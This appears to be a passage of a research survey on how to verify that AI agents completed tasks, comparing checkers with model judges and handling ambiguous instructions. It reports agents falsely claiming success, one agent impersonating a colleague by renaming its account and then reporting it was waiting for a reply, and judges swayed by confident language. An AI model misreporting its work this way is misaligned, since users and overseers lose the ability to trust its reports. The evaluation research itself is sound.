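The program did better because many of the errors were tiny or invisible on the screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. This looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells will find the error. In a terminal, the relevant output may have scrolled out of view.

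The tasks also favoured the program. OpenComputer includes only tasks that its checkers can verify, and Wei and colleagues excluded 17 that needed visual judgement. In a drawing program, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them. A judge would probably do better on tasks like this, on tasks with many acceptable results that nobody listed, and on tasks that depend on wording, such as the apology to the design team.

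A model had also helped to correct the checkers. Before the comparison, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and looked for disagreements between the checkers and a model evaluator. They traced 76 of these disagreements to faulty checkers and automatically repaired 68. On the 120 tasks, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, the checkers would have matched about 102 verdicts, only seven more than the judge. Where the state is readable, it seems sensible to use a model to find errors in the checker and the checker to give the verdict.

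A judge can also use programs. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built Gandalf, an agent that verifies work such as financial models and presentations. Gandalf opens copies of the files produced by the agent being judged, in their original formats, and runs code to check them, but it cannot change the originals. It could read the two spreadsheet cells as a checker does.

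Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria, which bankers had written and judged. About 21% of the criteria mainly required recalculating a figure, which suits a program, and about 16% concerned appearance, which suits a judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf found unmet criteria about as accurately as the best existing verifier, at a fifth of the cost. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.864 for Gandalf and 0.852 for the other verifier. Gandalf had some advantage because the researchers designed it around the kinds of check these tasks need. It also came first on a second set of office tasks, which they have not released.

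### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

For code, the natural judges are the maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how often maintainers would accept work that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) written by AI agents. In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

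The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. To measure how consistent they were, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their test pass rates, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

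The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. They rejected others that fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An agent that wrote one of these made the required change if the instruction was "fix this bug", but failed if it was "write a fix that we can merge". SWE-bench gives the agent only a report of the problem, but METR asked the maintainers whether they would merge the change, so part of the gap comes from METR's stricter question.

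Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the developers who wrote them often wanted to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other correct ones. METR found this problem in only one of 27 issues, but that sample was small and not random.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the exact gap may well differ for current agents. The broader finding, that code can pass tests without satisfying the people who have to use it, probably still holds.

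### Objections to using a judge

The 68% figure suggests that judges are inconsistent. Unlike a program, which gives the same verdict every time, people disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the question.

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Bankers: does the work meet this criterion? | 92.1% |
| Web experts: did the agent succeed? | 89.3% |
| Browserbase raters: did the agent succeed? | 79.6% |
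| Browserbase raters: did the agent proceed well? | 72.8% |
| Maintainers: would you merge this already accepted change? | 68% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the tasks and raters differ and the last row compares new decisions with old ones. Still, based on these figures, replacing one broad question with many narrow ones may help. The bankers answered about 100 questions per task, such as whether a total was correct.

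Models are inconsistent too. With identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's κ on the in-house set ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. Running the scoring steps several times and taking a majority vote reduces this variation, though voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter system that accepts an attempt only if every vote is positive. This greatly reduces false acceptances but presumably also rejects more successful attempts.

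A second complaint is cost. A checker costs almost nothing to run, while the Universal Verifier may need 65 model calls for one attempt. Dücker and colleagues stopped one test early because a verifier that used GPT-5.4 was too expensive. But somebody has to write a checker for each task, whereas a general judge needs only the instruction. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on how often the task recurs. Writing a checker is worth it if a developer will train an agent on the task thousands of times, but a judge is cheaper for a single job that would take a banker five hours.

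Model judges can also accept inaccurate accounts too easily. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge may have to assess fluent but inaccurate records, and Lù and colleagues found that judges often accepted an agent's mistaken account of its own work. Part of the remedy is to have the judge look for problems first. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge has to consider side effects and pointless repetition before it decides whether the agent succeeded. A stronger remedy is to let the judge check the environment itself, as Gandalf does. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for judges that use tools in this way. According to the survey, it is still an open problem whether any judge stays reliable while a developer trains an agent against it.

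The rater's standard may differ from the user's, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Even experts apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one with a screenshot from a phone.

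One reply is to write the standard down. Gandalf accepts general guidance along with the criteria, so a bank can specify its own conventions once for all tasks. The calendar's owner could do the same with a rule such as "no meetings after 15:00 on Fridays". She can also read a rubric, see where she disagrees with it, and cross out any criterion she doesn't care about. For her own tasks, her verdict should overrule that of a hypothetical reasonable user.

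But written guidance covers only the preferences that somebody thought to include. If the owner leaves at 14:00 on Fridays but has never mentioned it, a reasonable rater and the Universal Verifier would both accept a budget review at 15:00 that day.

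## Instructions that are ambiguous or leave things out

When the owner said "move the budget review to Friday", she didn't mention that she leaves at 14:00 on Fridays, and nobody could have noticed the omission from her words because the instruction sounds complete. Other instructions are visibly unclear. In both cases, someone has to decide which change the instruction requires before a verifier can test for it.

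### Five kinds of unclear instruction

| Problem | Instruction | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Move the review to Friday" | whether she means the budget review or the design review |
| Underspecification | "Move the budget review to Friday" | which free hour she would prefer |
| Vagueness | "Move the budget review to some time soon" | how late still counts as soon |
| False assumption | "Move the hiring review to Friday" | what she wants, since there is no hiring review |
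| Unwanted literal reading | "Move the budget review to the first free hour on Friday" | whether she would accept midnight |

An ambiguous instruction has multiple readings that require different changes, while an underspecified one has a single reading that leaves details open. A vague instruction has no sharp boundary between what satisfies it and what doesn't. If an agent is told to do something "soon", tomorrow counts and next year doesn't, but nobody can name the last day that would count.

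Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the starting state as well as the words. "Move the review" would be clear if the calendar held only one review. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a version of AppWorld in which agents have to consult a simulated user. It makes clear tasks unclear by removing words from the instruction or changing the data in the apps. For example, "Return the shirt I bought last week" becomes ambiguous when a second shirt bought that week is added to the order history.

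If an instruction rests on a false assumption, G contains no pair that begins with the actual calendar, so the agent cannot succeed at the task as stated. This differs from the empty change, where leaving the calendar alone is the correct result. A careless agent might create a "Hiring review" on Friday, and a checker that looked only for an entry with that title would pass the agent. In a similar task from Chen and colleagues, the user wants to exchange a shirt for a larger size that is out of stock. The agent must report this and ask for a new goal, and the checker then tests whether the agent achieved it.

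The literal reading in the last row is clear. The first free hour on Friday begins at midnight, so an agent that books it has followed the instruction exactly. The owner would still reject the result because she meant the first free working hour, as any human assistant would know. Being asked which hour she meant would annoy her almost as much as a wrong booking.

### Candidate changes and their probabilities

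One can represent an unclear instruction as several candidate changes, G₁ to Gₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1. The probability that a result is what the owner meant is then

P(sT) = Σ pᵢ, summed over every i for which (s0, sT) ∈ Gᵢ.

Suppose that when the owner says "move the review to Friday", she means the budget review with probability 0.7 and the design review with probability 0.3. An agent that moves only the budget review to a free hour has a 0.7 chance of doing what she meant.

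The same notation can represent vague words. Suppose "soon" means within two days with probability 0.2, within a week with probability 0.5 and within a month with probability 0.3. A review tomorrow satisfies all three meanings, so it counts as "soon" with probability 1. A review in five days counts with probability 0.8, and one in three weeks with probability 0.3.

Here the candidates are nested, because every result that meets a stricter one also meets the looser ones. The candidates for an underspecified instruction are often nested too. For example, "a free hour before 14:00" is a special case of "a free hour". The agent can then choose a result that satisfies every candidate, such as 11:00 on Friday, without asking. But the readings of an ambiguous instruction usually exclude each other. If the owner meant the budget review, it has to move from Monday and the design review has to stay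 on Wednesday, so no result can also satisfy the other reading.

### Three standards of success

A verifier could require the result to satisfy every reading of the instruction, at least one reading, or the reading the user meant. The table applies each standard to "move the review to Friday", assuming the user meant the budget review.

| What the agent moves to Friday | Every reading | At least one reading | The reading she meant |
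|---|---|---|---|
| Budget review | failure | success | success |
| Design review | failure | success | failure |
| Both | failure | failure | failure |

Requiring the result to satisfy every reading of an instruction works for "soon", but it makes "move the review" impossible to satisfy when there are two reviews. Moving both fails because, under each reading, the other move is a side effect. A checker that ignored side effects would pass an agent that moved both, which would be worse, since the owner asked for one move. The standard also becomes stricter with every reading somebody thinks of, however far-fetched.

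Accepting any reading has the opposite fault. It passes an agent that moved the wrong review, and it becomes more lenient as the list of readings grows. It does avoid failing an agent for doing something the words allowed. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from the tasks of existing benchmarks, which produced such cases. If "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users", every attempt fails the original test, although the agent may have done exactly what the new instruction says. *LHAW* classified these as new tasks and discarded them, which removed 18 of 233 candidates from one benchmark.

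The standard for success should be what the owner meant, because that is what she cares about, but it can be an unfair test of the agent. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) always scores attempts against the full intended task, including rules the agent never received. When the instructions omitted the rules, agents finished the work in 77.5% of attempts but succeeded in none. This result is useful to a user who might forget to mention that a folder is private, but it is weak evidence of how well agents follow rules.

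A benchmark also needs a record of what the user meant, which the task's writer usually supplies. If the designer stores only one correct calendar, with the budget review at 11:00, they have in effect changed the instruction to "Friday at 11:00", and people who see only the score won't know about the change.

The standard is fairer if the agent can find out what the user meant. Chen and colleagues store the missing information as questions and answers. A language model simulates the user and gives the stored answer if the agent asks a matching question. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. An agent that returns the wrong shirt could have avoided the mistake by asking the right question.

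### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that the owner loses 10 minutes if the agent moves the wrong review, and that answering a question takes her 1 minute. If the agent moves the budget review at once, with a 0.3 probability of being wrong, she loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. If it asks first and she answers clearly, she loses 1 minute, so it should ask. More generally, if p is the probability of a mistake, L the time she loses to a mistake and c the time she spends answering a question, asking is better when pL > c, which here means p > 0.1. If the agent were 95% sure, acting at once would lose her 0.5 minutes on average, less than the 1 minute needed to answer a question.

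Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for choosing among several questions and actions. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user's intent is θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if it is. Acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ.

For each possible question q, the agent estimates how likely each answer y is and what its new beliefs b_y would be. The value of the question is

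VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over y.

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, or acts if no question is worth more than c. In the example, V(b) is −3. After either answer the agent knows what to do and the expected loss is 0, so the question is worth 3, or 2 after subtracting c. A vaguer question, such as "could you say more?", might resolve the ambiguity only half the time. The expected loss, including c, would then be 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, barely better than the 3 from guessing.

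The numbers depend on how easily the mistake can be reversed. If the owner can put the review back in two minutes, acting wastes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes on average, and the agent should act unless its chance of error is above 50%. If she says "delete the review" and would lose 100 minutes to a wrong deletion, acting wastes 30 minutes on average, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

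But the owner can reverse a mistake only if she notices it. Suppose a wrong move causes a loss of 2 if she notices in time and 10 otherwise. If the agent says nothing and she notices half of its mistakes, the average loss per mistake is 6 and the expected loss from acting is 1.8, so the agent should still ask. If the agent reports which review it moved and she notices nine mistakes in ten, the average loss per mistake falls to 2.8 and the expected loss from acting to 0.84. Acting and telling her is then slightly better than asking.

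The same rule covers requests for approval. In one kind of task from Chen and colleagues, the instruction is clear but the price has risen, so the agent is uncertain whether the user still wants the purchase and has to check before buying. Timing matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes this and traces the decision to ask to work from the 1950s and 1960s on the value of information. A question about which review to move is much less useful after six colleagues have received the new time.

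Dong, Hu and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. One alternative, asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, ignores how serious a mistake would be. The rule can still fail because it relies on the language model's probability estimates. A model that assigns 95% probability to the wrong reading will act on it instead of asking.

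### Whether agents notice that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 500 problem reports of SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model shorten each report, removing details such as code and error messages. Another model played the user, answering only from the full report and a list of the files that needed changing.

The researchers tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them either a full or a shortened report and telling them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When it was told that asking questions was critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, when told to check that it had all the necessary information, asked questions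 on 91% of the shortened reports and 95% of the full ones, so its questions did not indicate that anything was missing.

In a separate experiment, the prompt required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder got about the same amount of information, but Claude needed four questions on average and Qwen needed six. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user would not know.

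All six models did better with answers than with the shortened report alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54%. The simulated user's list of files probably inflated some of these gains, because a real user may not know where the fault is.

Pu and colleagues tested newer models, from late 2025, on 285 tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. On 100 variants of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its share stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

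An agent asks fewer questions when it is told that the user is busy. When the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, which suggests that it dropped the less useful ones first.

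Huang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 20,160 attempts. They combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four harnesses (programs that manage a model's context and tools). Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. An attempt succeeded only if it finished the task and kept to the constraints. Results are given as percentages.

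| What the instruction lacked | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Any stated goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Clear context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Key context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Clear constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
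| Any stated constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents that asked questions received no reply. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each attempt that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that the user answers everything and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start, so the estimates are probably optimistic. They are still far below 76.5%, largely because agents seldom asked. Agents asked in about 10% of attempts on average with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth.

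Asking clarifying questions helps least when an instruction leaves out a constraint, probably because the agent does not notice the omission. An agent can tell when it does not know what to produce, but an instruction that fails to mention that a folder is off limits looks complete.

This may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Pu and colleagues report that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" can mislead agents more than deleting it, because agents confidently guess. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information, but their agents got no answers. In the estimates with answers, success was higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%), so an obvious gap seems less harmful if it leads the agent to ask and somebody replies.

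Current agents can do much better when they have the information that a user's instructions leave out. On the 516 tasks in AppWorld-UL, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 48.6% of the time. An agent that used GPT-5.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time, but this rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's private knowledge in advance. More than half of its failures therefore came from not obtaining or using that knowledge.

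Instructing an agent to ask clarifying questions may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to do so either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They propose training with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. The other depends on whether the query needed a question.

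### A user who answers when asked

In ThinkingBox-Bench, Microsoft's set of 507 business tasks, agents also have to get information from a simulated user. In one task, a hotel guest says only that she has a booking and would like a quiet room. The model playing the guest is given the booking reference and told that the room should be away from lifts and ice machines, but it reveals these details only if the agent asks. To pass, the agent has to add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. A judge also checks that the agent told the guest the request was subject to availability.

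GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, passed 65.4% of its attempts. It passed at least one of 20 attempts on 91.1% of the tasks but all 20 on only 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 each passed about 38% of their attempts, but Claude passed all 20 on 13.8% of tasks and Kimi on 3.2%. Each attempt began with the same records, but the simulated user may have worded its answers differently, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

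The benchmark tests an agent's ability to collect missing information better than its ability to notice that information is missing. An agent can hardly overlook a missing booking reference, because it can't find the booking without one. Microsoft's classification of failures has no category for not asking a necessary question, so the results don't show how often agents failed for that reason.

### What the verdict should record

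An agent that is unsure what the owner meant can ask, assume something and say so, or assume it silently. The table shows what happens when the instruction is "move the review to Friday" and the agent always guesses that the owner means the budget review.

| Agent | She meant the budget review | She meant the design review |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then acts | success after a question | success after a question |
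| Assumes and says so | success | failure, easy to notice |
| Assumes silently | success | failure, easy to miss |

An evaluator should judge the change the same way for the last two agents, because saying "I moved the budget review" does not make it the right review. But the report makes the mistake less harmful, as the earlier arithmetic shows, so the evaluator should record the report separately. A report matters much less if the agent has permanently deleted the wrong file.

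A designer who tests only the first column cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a well-informed action. As with the paired airline requests, the designer can fix this by testing both cases with the same instruction and calendar, changing only what the simulated user meant, and giving credit only if the agent succeeds both times. This would be too strict where a guess is reasonable, such as when one reading is much more likely and a mistake would do little harm. It is then fairer to weight the readings by their probability and subtract a penalty for any questions the agent asks.

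"Unfinished" is a more accurate verdict than "failed" when the agent has asked a question and the owner has not replied. The required change has not happened, but calling the attempt a failure would teach agents to guess. The agent should get an "unfinished" verdict only if the question was worth asking, because otherwise it could avoid every difficult task by asking about it. Chen and colleagues can partly automate this check, because their simulated user identifies which missing information each question concerns.

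### Answers already in the environment

An agent should not ask about something it can look up. The owner never mentioned that she leaves at 14:00 on Fridays, but her calendar may contain evidence of it. Suppose none of her last 12 Fridays has a meeting after 14:00. If she didn't mind such meetings, she might have had one on 30% of Fridays, and the chance of 12 Fridays without one would be 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. If the agent initially gave a 20% probability to her avoiding late Friday meetings, it should now give about 95%.

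Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for reinforcement learning in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before an agent arrives, so the starting state contains evidence of what they want. In the paper's main example, a person asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase in its path. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she has probably taken care not to break it.

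For each reward function the person might have, their algorithm works out how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot found it, across all the routes she could have taken. It then looks for the reward function that makes the observed state most likely and adds that function to the reward for the robot's task.

Unlike the penalties for side effects described earlier, this method can infer that a person wants a change. In one test, a battery-powered toy train was still running, but one of the two original batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that the person wanted to keep the train running, and the robot put in the remaining battery without being told to. The penalties discouraged this because using a battery is irreversible.

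The method fails if the person would never have had a reason to disturb the thing. When the vase stood far from her usual route, she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did, and broke it. A penalty for side effects would have prevented this. The calendar example has the same limit. If the owner would have had a late meeting on only 1% of Fridays even without trying to avoid them, 12 Fridays without one raise the probability that she avoids late Friday meetings only from 20% to 22%. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports the same failure with a later version of the algorithm.

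Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how its environment worked and that somebody had listed the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. They call these assumptions unrealistic. A language model can read a calendar without such a list, but it also needs to know who or what produced the patterns in it. If the office closes at 14:00 on Fridays, empty Friday afternoons are not evidence of the owner's preferences.

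What the user does after giving an instruction can also help clarify it. Min, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Situated Instruction Following*, point out that "can you bring me a cup?" probably refers to a dirty cup if the speaker is wearing rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, and to a clean one if she is at the bathroom sink. In some of their tasks, a simulated person asks for a cup and says she will be in the bathroom, but the house has several bathrooms. The robot can tell which one she means by watching which way she walks.

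### Whether the user has decided yet

Judging success by what the user meant assumes that she meant something definite. Suppose the agent moves the budget review to 9:00 on Friday and she says "not that early". If she has always disliked early meetings, that preference was part of the required change from the start, and 9:00 was wrong even if the agent had no way of knowing. But if she had no opinion until she saw the review right before her dentist appointment, there was no intention for the agent to discover, and "not that early" is a new instruction.

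One test is whether the owner would have given the same answer before seeing the result. The test is imperfect because a question can also create a preference. If the agent asks "9:00 or 11:00?", she may think about the dentist for the first time. The decision rule from Dong, Hu and colleagues doesn't account for this, since it treats the user's intent as fixed and a question as a way to reveal it.

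Chen and colleagues recognise that people often start with a vague goal and refine it as they learn more. For example, a user who hears that the larger shirt is out of stock might decide to keep the one she has. But the researchers wrote their simulated user's answers before the agent started, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can discover a decision that was already made. The person in the house with several bathrooms also follows a route the researchers fixed in advance.

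It seems best to judge success by the latest instruction or answer the agent had received when it acted. If the owner had no preference about the hour at that point, the move to 9:00 was a success, and moving the review again is a second task. She may find this distinction pointless, since she has to write another message either way. It matters more to a developer, who would otherwise penalise the agent for not predicting a preference that did not yet exist.

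## Changes that cannot be observed directly

Even when it is clear what the owner wanted, a verifier still has to find out whether it happened. The definition of success refers to the states s0 and sT, but a verifier receives only observations of them, such as a screenshot, a confirmation email or the agent's own report. Any of these can look the same whether the agent succeeded or failed.

### Four reasons a change escapes observation

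| Reason | Example | Evidence a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier lacks access | An airline's database records a refund, but the customer sees only a confirmation page | A call to the airline |
| The effect comes later | The refund should arrive within five working days | The bank statement after five days |
| The change is in someone's mind | The design team should know that the review has moved | Replies from the team |
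| The agent can alter the evidence | The agent writes the log that the verifier reads | A record the agent cannot write to |

Benchmarks that check a database can usually read all the state they need, because their designers control the environment. τ-bench's checker, for example, can read every booking in its simulated airline's database. Someone who sends an agent to a real airline's website cannot read the airline's database, so she may never discover a failure that the benchmark would have detected. Some deployed systems do have this access, for example when a company runs an agent on its own database.

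Letting the simulated customer check the state may also make false claims rarer, which would explain why they were so uncommon in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. But Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the benchmark that allows such checks, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

If the effect comes later, the verifier can wait for it, but a developer training an agent needs a verdict sooner. Waiting also gives other people more time to act, which makes it harder to tell what the agent caused. One option is to accept an earlier sign, such as an airline's acceptance of a refund request, and then check a sample of bank statements to find out how often the money arrived.

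When a task requires changing what someone knows, it is easy to mistake the message for the change itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A checker that searched the sent messages for a question addressed to Alex would have found one. A reply from Alex would have been much better evidence that he had received the question.

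Better access does not help if the agent can alter what the verifier reads, which it may do without trying to deceive. For example, an agent that ticks off an item on a to-do list changes the evidence for any verifier that relies on the list, whether or not the work is finished. The next section covers agents that aim at the scorer, a more serious version of this problem.

### The arithmetic of imperfect evidence

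Suppose a verifier that checks only screenshots accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the outcomes of 100 attempts by each of two agents.

| | Agent right 80% of the time | Agent right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 76 | 19 |
| Wrong results accepted | 4 | 16 |
| All accepted results | 80 | 35 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 5% | 46% |

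The verifier is equally good in both columns. In general, if p is the agent's true success rate, t the share of correct results the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong results it accepts, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The share of success verdicts that are wrong rises as the agent's true success rate, p, falls, so these verdicts are least reliable on the tasks the agent fails most often. A developer who tests a verifier on easy tasks and then uses it on hard ones will therefore trust it too much. The verifier's overall scores can also mislead. Its reported success rate for the better agent, 80%, happens to be correct, but it reports 35% for the weaker agent, whose true rate is 20%.

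The verifier's overall accuracy can hide this problem. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the verifier gives the correct verdict in about 94% of attempts. A program that accepts every attempt is correct in 95%, although it never detects a failure. Anyone testing a verifier should therefore measure f separately, using only attempts that really failed.

Estimating f, the share of failures that the verifier accepts, takes many attempts. If an agent is right 80% of the time, 100 attempts contain about 20 failures. If the verifier accepts four of them, the estimate of f is 20%, but the true value could plausibly be between 6% and 44%. A designer can add artificial failures, like the near misses used to test Veritas. But an agent's own failures may be harder to detect, for instance because they come with a confident message, so the sample should include them too.

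With reliable estimates of t and f, one can correct a score. If the verifier accepts a share A of all attempts, then

p = (A − f) / (t − f).

For the weaker agent this gives (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.20, its true success rate. This corrects the average, but it doesn't identify which 16 of the 35 accepted results are wrong.

A second source of evidence can help. Suppose an attempt passes only if two verifiers accept it, and the second has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently. About 18 correct results and three wrong ones would then pass, so the share of passing results that are wrong would fall from 46% to 15%. But if both verifiers read the same screenshot, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller.

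### What agents claim and what they achieved

The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own claim. Advani tested such claims on AppWorld as well as on the customer-service tasks described at the beginning. An AppWorld agent can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, and the benchmark's tests independently check the data in the apps. Finding false claims of success therefore doesn't require interpreting the agent's wording.

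Advani collected 1,879 failed attempts in which the agent had written a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) that status was "success". This is the false acceptance rate f for a verifier that accepts the agent's status, not the share of all claims that were false. It covers two of four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished, and it leaves out 3,120 attempts with no status. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. The newer models in the customer-service tasks varied widely. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

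Model judges did not reliably distinguish false successes from real ones when Advani tested them on a sample of the customer-service attempts. Advani used five judges and worded the instructions in five ways. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, did not improve on it.

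Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated attempts that ended with a confident claim as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than attempts that ended with an admission of failure. In line with this, removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64. But 0.64 is still poor, so the final message cannot be the whole problem.

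On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agents' requests to the apps, and their best score was 0.54. According to Advani, the judges took long and complex sequences of requests as a sign of success. The low score is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the test compared false successes with failures the agents admitted. A perfect judge of completion would have rated both groups as failures and scored about 0.5.

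A much simpler program did better than the judges on the customer-service tasks. It learned which words and pairs of words were typical of false success. When it flagged 10% of attempts for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of the attempts it flagged had succeeded. Its AUROC also fell from above 0.8 to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. The program is a good way to choose which attempts to check, but it only detects patterns in wording, so it cannot confirm that a refund was made.

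Robots have the same problem with physical changes. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) used language models to control a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room home. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires temporarily putting one of them somewhere else. At the end of each task, the agent reported whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared its report with the positions of the objects in the simulator. The table shows actual success.

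| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 attempts | 44.4% of 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 | 100% of 16 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 |

Every model with failed attempts claimed success in some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 claimed success every time. Its claims were right in about 88% of attempts across both tasks, but f was 100%, so the claims gave no information about which attempts had failed. The models date from 2025, two of them ran in compressed versions that may have been less capable, and the objects always started in the same places, so the exact rates are a poor guide to newer robots.

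After finishing the first task, an agent sometimes refused the second because it wrongly believed that the swap was already done. False claims could also affect later attempts, because the robot stored its reports in a memory that it searched when planning. A failed plan labelled "success" could then serve as an example for the next one. Shaji and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping objects as its memory grew, though the effect of memory was inconclusive overall. The robot had a tool that listed nearby objects and their locations, so requiring it to use the tool before reporting would have been an easy precaution.

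### Reconstructing the state from the record

The record of an attempt often contains evidence that the agent ignored. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of them (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In 19 cases an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, asked to find gyms, noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

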